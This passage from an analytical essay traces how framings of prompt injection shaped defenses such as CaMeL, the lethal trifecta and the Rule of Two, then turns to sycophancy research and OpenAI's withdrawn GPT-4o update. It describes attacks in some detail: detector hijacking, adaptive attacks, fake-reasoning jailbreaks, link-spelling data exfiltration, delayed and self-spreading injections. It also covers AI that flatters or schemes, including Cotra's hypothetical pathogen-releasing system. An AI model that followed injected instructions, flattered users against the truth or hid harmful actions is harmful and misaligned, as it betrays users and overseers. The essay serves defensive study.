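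This training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance by up to 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attacks not included in the training. The model also refused harmless requests more often on two tests designed to resemble attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working.

The rule about web pages shows how hard it is to define "data". If someone asks an agent to install a program by following the steps on its website, the agent has to follow instructions from a web page. The same sentence can be data in one task and a legitimate instruction in another. This problem doesn't arise with a database, because the programmer decides in advance that an input such as an author's name will be treated as data.

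Later work has added more levels to the instruction hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, penalizes violations near the top more heavily, and compares them to the access rules of secure computer systems. It still says that prompt injection is commonly attributed to the lack of a mechanism for distinguishing instructions from data.

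### Looking for attacks

A detector filters input for injections but leaves instructions and data mixed, so it is closer to screening database input for suspicious text than to using a parameterized query. Within days of naming the attack, Willison objected that a detector built from a language model is open to the same attack. In one demonstration, the text being checked included an instruction to report that no injection had taken place, and the detector followed it.

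Detectors also have to avoid blocking ordinary messages, many of which contain words such as "ignore" or "system". *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared several types of detector and found that none was best in every setting. Detectors based on the same kind of network as language models did best overall, but a much simpler word-based detector was competitive on a set of difficult harmless messages and injections. A company that relied on a single benchmark could easily choose the wrong detector.

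### Testing against attackers who adapt

Most early evaluations used a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this reveals little, because a real attacker will study the defense and change the attack. They tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using both automated attackers and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The automated attackers repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack. Attackers' reported success rates had originally been near zero for most of the defenses, but rose above 90% for most of them in these tests.

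Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, but both let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. In a test with agents, Meta SecAlign, a later and larger version of SecAlign, let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%. Many successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked much ordinary text.

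Researchers including Chawin Sitawarin, who had helped develop StruQ, broke it in every case they tried. Its developers had attacked it with near copies of its markers, which worked at most 1% of the time. The new attacks often imitated the wording of a system message instead. The comparison with databases fails most clearly here, because text in a parameterized query cannot become a command by resembling one.

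Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, when the defense was a detector, showed them its confidence score after each attempt. Many real attackers have neither advantage. The researchers still considered detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Their results can't be used to rank the defenses, because they tested the defenses on different tasks.

### Results from 2026

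OpenAI has since made adaptive attacks part of training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find prompt injections. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and other models for resisting them, so both improved together. In a set of scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on, it successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84%, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

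The most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions. Attacks through tools and outside content succeeded much more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates of 3.77% against Sol and 2.94% to 3.32% against two other versions. The tests differed in more than the route of attack, so the figures don't show exactly how much harder outside content is to handle. But the gap is what we would expect if models have more trouble with text they must use than with users they can refuse.

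The next model narrowed the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and resistance to direct attacks reached 99.99%. The company also dropped some older tests of known attacks because recent models had almost perfect scores on them. In August, for example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that an updated GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score on known attacks through connected applications.

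GPT-Red supplied attacks for training as well as for testing, so a different attacker might do better. A low average can also hide the risk from someone who keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

With *p* = 0.21% and 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 34%. Real attempts are not independent, though. VentureBeat reports figures from an Anthropic system card released in February 2026. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and repeated attempts raised the rate to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. If the attempts without safeguards had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth, so some targets were probably much more resistant than others.

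### Whether the comparison promised a cure

Willison's first post said that the solution "may end up looking something like" a parameterized query, but added "I have no idea how feasible this is". Four days later, Willison wrote "I know how to beat XSS, and SQL injection", but did not know how to beat prompt injection. (XSS is a similar attack on web pages.) Willison still hoped that AI companies would offer a "clean separation" between instructions and user input, and wanted research to prove that it worked.

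Chen and colleagues expressed the hope more strongly, writing that a model trained to follow only the instruction part of a structured query would be "immune to prompt injection attacks", although they also reported that their own system, StruQ, was not fully secure. The comparison led them to expect that a cure would involve separating instructions from data, but they did not claim to have found one. Britain's cyber security agency later rejected the comparison.

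The comparison may also have led people to see partly effective defenses as failures. Willison argued that if a protection against SQL injection worked 99% of the time, someone would soon find an exploit that got through. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra's 99.79% is not good enough, and developers also need to limit what a misled model can do. Anthropic judged its jailbreak classifiers differently, by counting serious failures per million queries. But security engineers hold many products to strict standards, so Willison might have demanded near certainty whatever the attack was called.

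### Reasons to separate anyway

The name "prompt injection" cannot explain why developers began to label the parts of a prompt, because they would have wanted some separation even if nobody had ever attacked a model. If a translation program receives "Please reply by Friday", it should translate the sentence, not reply. The GPT-3 model with separate fields for instructions and input already existed when Willison proposed separating them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that chatbot developers outside security also used special tokens to mark where each message began.

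The comparison with SQL injection is a better explanation for the form that StruQ took. Its developers used prepared statements to argue for a design with separate inputs, reserved markers and a filter, which is stronger evidence than anything in the history of "hallucination" or "jailbreak". But they presented databases as one example of a pattern that security researchers had known for decades, and they published in a security venue. Preamble's use of "command injection" suggests that people with that background would have recognized the pattern without the term "prompt injection". OpenAI's researchers reached a similar design partly by comparing models to operating systems.

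Chen and Wagner's work allows a closer comparison because they treated the same failure first as an injection and then as a problem of adversarial training, the standard defense against adversarial examples. StruQ separated instructions from data in the prompt and changed how the model was trained. SecAlign kept that separation and changed what the training rewarded. The second framing suggested a different remedy to some of the same people, who were still working on similar models. But they had a more immediate reason to look for one, since optimized attacks were still getting past StruQ more than half the time.

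## Later descriptions of prompt injection and the defenses they favor

By 2025, developers could train a model to ignore many injected instructions, but attackers who adapted their methods still succeeded. Security specialists and researchers began to describe the problem as a confused deputy, social engineering, malware or role confusion. Most of these descriptions favor containment, which limits the harm a misled model can do, although "role confusion" again favors separating instructions from data. The main containment designs are older than the official statements that adopted the new terms.

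### A deputy with two masters

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. The standard example, from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. Customers of a computing service could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records with debugging output.

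The compiler had authority from both the customer and the company and no way to keep the two separate. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file and would not have had one for the billing records, so the compiler would not have needed to check whether the request looked suspicious.

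In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which called the comparison between the two dangerous. David C had noticed that many security professionals with experience of websites assumed the problems were alike. Because a model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data, prompt injection may never have a complete cure.

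David C proposed treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy such as Hardy's compiler, but they can only reduce how often a model gets confused and how much damage follows. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for an application, a language model may be a bad choice for it.

On this view, the most important controls are ordinary software rules that restrict what the system can do. David C endorsed a simple one from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should have no tools that its owner would refuse to give the stranger. David C also advised logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts. The guidance still recommends marking untrusted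 text to make attacks harder, so the new description added to the separation defenses without replacing them.

### Keeping the tools away from the text

Willison, who had popularized the name "prompt injection", proposed a containment design long before the NCSC's statement. Because the obvious fixes had failed, Willison (2023) asked in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* what kind of assistant developers could still build safely. The design uses two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but it never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

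If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under a label, such as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1, without receiving the email itself.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores its summary as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2 to the user.

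If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only produce text. Willison nevertheless called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a malicious summary could still persuade the user to copy private data into a website.

The design also leaves a gap that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out in 2025. If a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a confidential document, an attacker cannot change this plan, because the privileged model never receives the email. But the quarantined model supplies the address, and an instruction hidden in the email could make it supply the attacker's address instead, so that the document goes to the attacker.

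Debenedetti and colleagues' system, CaMeL, keeps track of where each piece of information came from. The name is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", and the system attaches capabilities to data as tags that record its source and who may read it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it would handle the reminder. The privileged model first writes a short program, roughly like this:

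`message = latest_email()`
`address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", message)`
`send_email(address, "Reminder: we have a meeting tomorrow")`

A special interpreter then runs the program one step at a time and applies rules to each step.

| Step | Source of the information | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the latest email | Whoever wrote the email | Always allowed |
| Extract Bob's address | The email, so still untrusted | The result must have the form of an email address |
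| Send the reminder | The recipient's address came from the email | Allowed if the user's policy trusts the address; otherwise the user must approve |

The rule in the last row works even if the injection completely fools the quarantined model. It does not guarantee that the right person gets the message, since an injection might substitute the address of someone else the user trusts. Users or companies also have to write and maintain the policies, and people who get too many approval requests may stop reading them.

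*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a subtler leak, in which a program repeats a harmless web request a number of times equal to a secret value. Anyone who can count the requests learns the value, even though the program never sends the value itself.

### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office-style tasks and plants injections in the material they use. Evaluators agree that CaMeL stops nearly all of these attacks but disagree about how well it still performs tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, while Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that in a new run CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks (30%),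 while SecureClaw completed 59.

SecureClaw's developers have a reason to favor their own system, and they had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run the comparison. CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before any tool returns results, so it must be given the format of those results in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents working together, found that the tool descriptions had to include this information for reasonable performance. Some of the gap between 67% and 30% may therefore come from how CaMeL was set up.

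Planning in advance is harder still for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to such agents, which then use 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The fixed plan does not determine what the agent will see, and fake cookie banners remained a problem. The researchers' additional checks could not reliably tell them from real ones without also blocking legitimate pages.

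### Three dangerous abilities

CaMeL requires a developer to rebuild the agent. A simpler approach is to limit which abilities an agent has at the same time. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The assistant in the Slack attack had all three, since it searched private messages, read a stranger's post, and displayed a link that could send data out. Willison advised users never to combine all three.

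Removing any one of these abilities blocks this kind of theft. Willison listed such attacks on more than a dozen products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023, and noted that the vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by removing the last ability, which closed the route through which the data escaped.

Closing every route for extracting data is difficult. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* says that Claude's web tool could open only addresses the user had typed, search results, and links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and instructed Claude to follow the links that spelled out the user's name. The site collected the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

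Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadened Willison's list to include actions other than sending data. The rule says that, within one session, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these abilities:

- **A:** processing untrustworthy input
- **B:** access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** changing something or communicating with the outside world

Meta's example is an assistant that reads email, searches the inbox and sends replies. A spam message could instruct it to forward private email to an attacker. The developer could guard against this by letting in messages only from trusted senders, running the assistant without real private data, or requiring a person to approve messages to new recipients. An agent that needs to read untrusted content, access private data and send messages should have a human supervisor or some other reliable check.

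Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) welcomed the broader list in Meta's Agents Rule of Two, because his "lethal trifecta" covered only data theft. But Willison later objected that an agent without access to private data can still do harm if it processes untrusted input and can change state or communicate externally. For example, an agent that fills in web forms could follow a malicious page's instructions about what to submit.

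The rule also relies heavily on human approval, as CaMeL does when a recipient is unknown. Anthropic tested such approval with 1,053 paid developers using its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. According to Willison, Anthropic reported that its automatic checker would have blocked 89% of these actions. A design that depends on people to catch the remaining attacks may therefore be much weaker than it appears.

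### An agent as a customer-service worker

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) compares prompt injection to social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away money or information. OpenAI had found that the most effective real attacks were no longer blunt orders to ignore previous instructions. One such attack, from 2025, was an email that looked like a follow-up to a restructuring meeting. It mentioned a deadline for job descriptions and said the reader's assistant was fully authorized to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance" system. The attack worked in half of the tests in which a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's email.

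A filter cannot easily catch such a message, because recognizing it is like recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software limits the size of refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI advises developers to build the controls that a person in the agent's position would work under.

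OpenAI combines this comparison with source–sink analysis, an older method in software security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For example, a web page might be the source, and the ability to open a link might be the sink if the link's address can contain private data. OpenAI's Safe Url feature checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. If so, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI says most attacks fail before this point because the model's training makes it refuse.

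The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected to an earlier version of the comparison between prompt injection and social engineering. It argued that prompt injection exploits a flaw in the technology, while social engineering exploits human weaknesses, such as trust and haste, that companies can train people to resist. The comparison therefore moves responsibility for the flaw from OpenAI to users. This objection is weaker against the March statement, which mostly recommends limits that developers must build. But OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* does ask users to do some of the work, by restricting an agent's access, giving it specific instructions and reading requests for confirmation carefully.

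*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark, gives a more direct reason to doubt that the two problems are the same. In its tests, an AI attacker sent messages to agents that controlled simulated payment, shopping and work accounts. The attacker might pose as a relative, ask for a small sum and work up to a larger one. In a second version of each conversation, it also inserted instructions, such as to ignore safety rules and transfer the money. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on the Chinese-language tasks.

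| Agent's model | Deception only | Deception and injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with added safety instructions | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |

Safety instructions made GPT-5.4 almost immune to deception, but injected instructions still defeated it 45% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did better when the attacker added injections, perhaps because they revealed that something was wrong. He and colleagues conclude that resisting social engineering and resisting injection are independent abilities. The experiment did not test injection alone, so it cannot fully separate the two abilities, but it does show that developers who test for one should not assume that a model also has the other.

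The same study supports OpenAI's remedy even though it casts doubt on the comparison. The agents could often check the attacker's story, for instance by calling the relative, but on average the models checked only about 14.5% of the claims they could have verified. Limits that do not depend on the model's judgment would help against either kind of attack.

### Malware that arrives in stages

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that "prompt injection" now covers attacks that behave like malware. They think the comparison with SQL injection encourages people to think a sufficiently accurate classifier could solve the problem. They prefer the term "promptware" and divide an attack into seven stages, adapting the "kill chain" that security teams use to analyze network intrusions.

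| Stage | What happens | Example of a defense |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the prompt | Input filters |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak overcomes the model's refusals | Refusal training |
| Reconnaissance | The injected prompt finds out what the system can reach | None found |
| Persistence | Instructions remain in the agent's memory or documents | Resetting the memory |
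| Command and control | The attacker sends further instructions | Input filters |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other programs or people | Limiting each step to the tools it needs |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data or money | Isolating the agent's actions |

Attackers can skip or combine stages. Brodt and colleagues counted the stages of the attacks in 36 papers and incidents. At least 21 attacks went through four or more stages according to their abstract, but at least 15 according to their introduction. By either count, some attacks continue well beyond the first prompt.

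This description directs attention to defenses that would seem irrelevant if the problem were a single bad input. In July 2026, Willison discussed an attack by Håkon Måløy on Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Hidden instructions in one document made Copilot alter a second document and copy the instructions into it, so the second could infect a third. Checking whether an output repeats suspicious text from the input could slow the spread, even if the first document had already misled Copilot.

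The stages also reveal weaknesses in containment designs. In one common design, the agent makes a plan before it reads any untrusted text and then sticks to it. Brodt and colleagues describe attacks that get around this by planting an instruction that takes effect later, such as when the user says "thanks". The agent then makes a new plan with the instruction already in its context.

Brodt and colleagues found no defenses against reconnaissance, and only three each against lateral movement and against command and control. Listing the stages of an attack made these gaps visible, and a description could plausibly influence future work in this way. But the defenses they found came from earlier research, much of which used other names for the problem, so their survey does not show that calling it malware has produced new defenses.

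### How a model identifies who is speaking

Role confusion is the only one of these descriptions based on measurements inside a model. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, asked whether models keep track of the markers that show who wrote each part of a prompt. They took ordinary web text and placed identical passages inside the markers for five roles: the system, the user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and the output of a tool. They then trained a linear probe, like the ones in Anthropic's jailbreak filters, to identify the role from the model's activations. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. For a token *t* with activations *hₜ*, the probe gives:

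Userness(*t*) = *P*(user | *hₜ*)

Next, they put real user messages inside the markers for tool output, as if the messages had come from a web page. If the model relied on the markers, Userness should have fallen to nearly zero. In the four models they tested, average Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, so text that sounded like a user's still registered as a user's despite its label.

To find out whether this matters for attacks, they wrote 212 introductions to a command to send a secret file to an outside server. Some introductions claimed that the command came from the user, and others imitated the format of a chat. An agent then summarized web pages containing these texts. In 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command's Userness was lowest and 70% when it was highest. The introductions might have affected the agent in other ways, but Userness still predicted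 success among introductions that made the same claim about who was speaking.

In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues added fake reasoning to harmful requests, written in the style of the target model's private reasoning. The fake reasoning could be absurd, such as a claim that drug synthesis was permitted because the user was wearing a green shirt. These attacks succeeded 61% of the time. When another model rewrote the fake reasoning to keep the argument but remove the style, success fell to 10%. This helps explain why attackers could defeat StruQ, the defense based on separate inputs, by imitating the wording of a system message.

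Ye and colleagues want developers to build models whose internal activations keep the roles apart, which would separate them at a deeper level than StruQ's markers do. They suggest using probes to test whether a defense does this. They reject further training on known attacks because it would never end and could also lead models to treat legitimate requests as suspect. They tested only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may keep the roles apart better.

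### Whether the descriptions changed the defenses

The dates make it unlikely that the new official descriptions led to the main containment designs.

| Date | Containment design or advice | New description |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Willison's two-model design | Willison mentions confused deputies in the same post |
| August 2023 | NCSC advice to plan for the worst case | |
| Spring 2025 | CaMeL | |
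| June 2025 | The lethal trifecta | |
| October 2025 | The Rule of Two | |
| December 2025 | | The NCSC's "inherently confusable deputy" |
| January 2026 | | The seven stages of promptware |
| March 2026 | OpenAI describes Safe Url | OpenAI's account of social engineering; role confusion |

The first row complicates this argument, because Willison used the older term "confused deputy" while proposing a containment design. But he said he proposed it because existing fixes had failed, and he considered human approval, not capabilities, the best defense then available against confused-deputy attacks. He also looked for a different kind of cure even though he had promoted the comparison with SQL injection.

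The NCSC offers an unusually close test of whether renaming a flaw changes the advice about it. Its August 2023 guidance, which used the term "prompt injection", already suggested that the flaw might be inherent in language models, and told organizations to make sure they were happy with the "worst case scenario" of whatever an application was allowed to do. TechFinitive's *AI chatbots a security risk due to LLMs* attributes the 2023 guidance to David C, and The Washington Times (2023) gives the same job title that appears on the 2025 post. The same official therefore gave the same basic advice under both descriptions.

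The later guidance is more specific about software limits and about dropping the model's privileges. But David C cites CaMeL and a related paper on safe designs as sources for this approach, so the designs influenced the new description at least as much as it influenced the guidance.

There is better evidence that the new terms helped people explain and extend containment. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), which the security company Semgrep posted the month after the NCSC published its statement, goes directly from "confusable deputies" to capabilities as the solution. OpenAI says its social-engineering "mindset" informed the protections in ChatGPT, and its advice to copy the controls on human workers follows from the comparison with social engineering. But OpenAI also credits source–sink analysis, and companies had been blocking ways for data to leak since 2023. OpenAI also still trains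 models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones.

The growth of agents better explains the timing. In 2022, an injection could make a translation program or a Twitter bot produce embarrassing text, but it could do little other harm. By April 2023, developers were connecting models to email and other tools, and Willison proposed his design in response. Meta likewise justifies the Rule of Two by pointing to the access that useful agents need. Agents made injections more dangerous and had more abilities that developers could restrict, so their growth could have led to both the new descriptions and the new defenses.

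Containment can also work against attacks that none of the descriptions fit. In August 2026, Johann Rehberger reported a way to make Claude Code download an archive and run an ordinary-looking program, which then loaded a malicious file from the archive. The attack worked about 80% of the time. After a reader pointed out that the model had never followed the attacker's instructions, Willison agreed that this was not a classic prompt injection and called it a "confused environment attack". Separating instructions from data would not have stopped it. Rehberger recommended running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords to steal, which would limit the damage whatever the attack is called.

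OpenAI's security specialists published their account in the same month as Ye and colleagues, and both wrote about much the same technology. OpenAI recommended limits on what an agent can do, while Ye and colleagues wanted to change how a model represents its input. We would expect this difference if names influence defenses by attracting different communities, but each group's profession may have shaped its choice of defense before any name did. People who run a product can quickly restrict its links, while people who study activations are likely to look for a flaw in the activations.

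## Sycophancy: from a thought experiment to a product fault

AI safety researchers adopted the word "sycophancy" in 2021 for a danger they expected from future systems. Within two years, they were measuring it in ordinary chatbots, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it was too sycophantic. Their original explanation was that people reward agreement, so a model trained on people's ratings learns to agree. Later evidence only partly supports this. Researchers also define sycophancy in several ways, and the definition they choose affects which defenses make sense.

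### An eight-year-old hires a chief executive

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (September 2021), Ajeya Cotra imagined an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child cannot check résumés or references and can only watch how the applicants behave. Some are "saints", who want to help; some are "sycophants", who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term; and some are "schemers", who have plans of their own. The child stands for the people who train a powerful AI system, and hiring stands for training.

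Cotra's sycophants were much more dangerous than a chatbot that praises bad poetry. A system rewarded for developing vaccines quickly might secretly release a pathogen so it could produce the cure. Punishing such behavior might make the system honest, or might only teach it to hide what it does. Cotra acknowledged that more optimistic researchers found the three characters too anthropomorphic.

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic turned the idea into a test in 2022. In their prompts, a user described their views and then asked a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or language research. A sycophantic model would tend to choose the answer that matched those views. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the results: larger models were more sycophantic, and RLHF (training on human ratings) did not reduce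 the problem and sometimes made it worse.

### Why ratings might reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues defined sycophancy as a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways, a definition they took from Cotra and Perez. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

| What the user did | What happened |
|---|---|
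| Claimed to like or dislike a poem, argument or solution | The assistants' feedback became more positive or more negative to match |
| Replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| Tentatively suggested a wrong answer | Accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most |
| Credited a famous poem to the wrong poet | The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked |

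Under the proposed mechanism, raters choose an agreeable answer slightly more often than its quality deserves. The preference model, the second model in RLHF, then gives agreement a higher score, and training passes that bias on to the chatbot.

To check the first step, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 labeled each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted this model:

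*P*(A preferred to B) = σ(*α*₁*φ*₁ + … + *α*₂₃*φ*₂₃)

Each *φ* is 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each *α* is the weight that raters seem to give the feature, and σ again converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose matching the user's beliefs had a weight of 0.2 and truthfulness a weight of 0.1. A response that agreed with the user but was less truthful would have a sum of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and raters would choose it about 52.5% of the time.

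Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred. But no single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made raters more likely to prefer a response.

The later steps were less clear. Claude 2 gave more sycophantic feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as Anthropic trained it against its preference model. However, when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of several answers, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. The model was also sycophantic before training against the preference model began, so ratings cannot be the whole explanation.

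In another experiment, crowd workers compared convincing defenses of a misconception with responses that corrected it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The workers did not hold the misconceptions, so the defenses did not flatter them. They probably chose wrong answers because the answers were persuasive and they had no way to look up the facts. Using better-informed raters might fix that problem, but not necessarily raters' preference for being told they are right.

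### Early remedies

Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to teach models that a claim's truth does not depend on the user's opinion. They turned examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, and added an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with each one. They removed any claim that the model could not already judge, because training on it might teach the model to agree or disagree at random. They then trained the model to judge the remaining claims correctly, whatever the professor's opinion.

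After this training, models repeated users' opinions on subjective questions 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The researchers also tested false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the training, most models rejected these sums when asked directly but accepted them when the user did. Afterward, the larger models were almost always right in both cases, but the smallest model agreed with every false sum.

The same study gives another reason to doubt that ratings are the only cause. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, without RLHF, made it repeat users' opinions 26% more often. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training examples did not distinguish opinions from instructions, so the model followed both.

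Sharma and colleagues suggested other remedies, including combining more people's judgments, helping raters check answers, having models debate each other, and changing a model's internal activations. They also made a preference model favor sycophantic answers less by adding a request for truthfulness to the conversations it scored.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's staff had decided that the model was not behaving as they intended. They changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

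OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found this account "relatively thin". Three days after publishing it, OpenAI gave a much more detailed explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

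A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let *w* be the weight of the main signal, so that a response's total reward is:

*w* × main score + (1 − *w*) × user score

| Response | Main score | User score | Total if *w* = 0.8 | Total if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The main signal favors honesty in both cases, but flattery earns more once *w* falls below 0.6. Nobody has to reward flattery on purpose.

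OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had just added to training, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that pleased people too much. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI ran before releases specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

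OpenAI's tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they could miss bad advice to an ordinary user, just as an attack success rate could. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly used the results to track progress.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early.

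Sycophancy already had a name, but OpenAI did not build a test for it in time. The company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI also did not need a diagnosis to restore an older model. The name may have made the fault easier to explain, since earlier research on sycophancy had pointed to human feedback. But the engineers knew they had just added a new feedback signal, and would have had reason to suspect it whatever they called the problem.

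### How much the ratings explain

The GPT-4o episode seems to confirm the rating theory, but it involved one new signal at one company. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined how often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses in three large collections of human ratings, including the one that Sharma and colleagues had used.

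| Collection | Who chose | Preferred response was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

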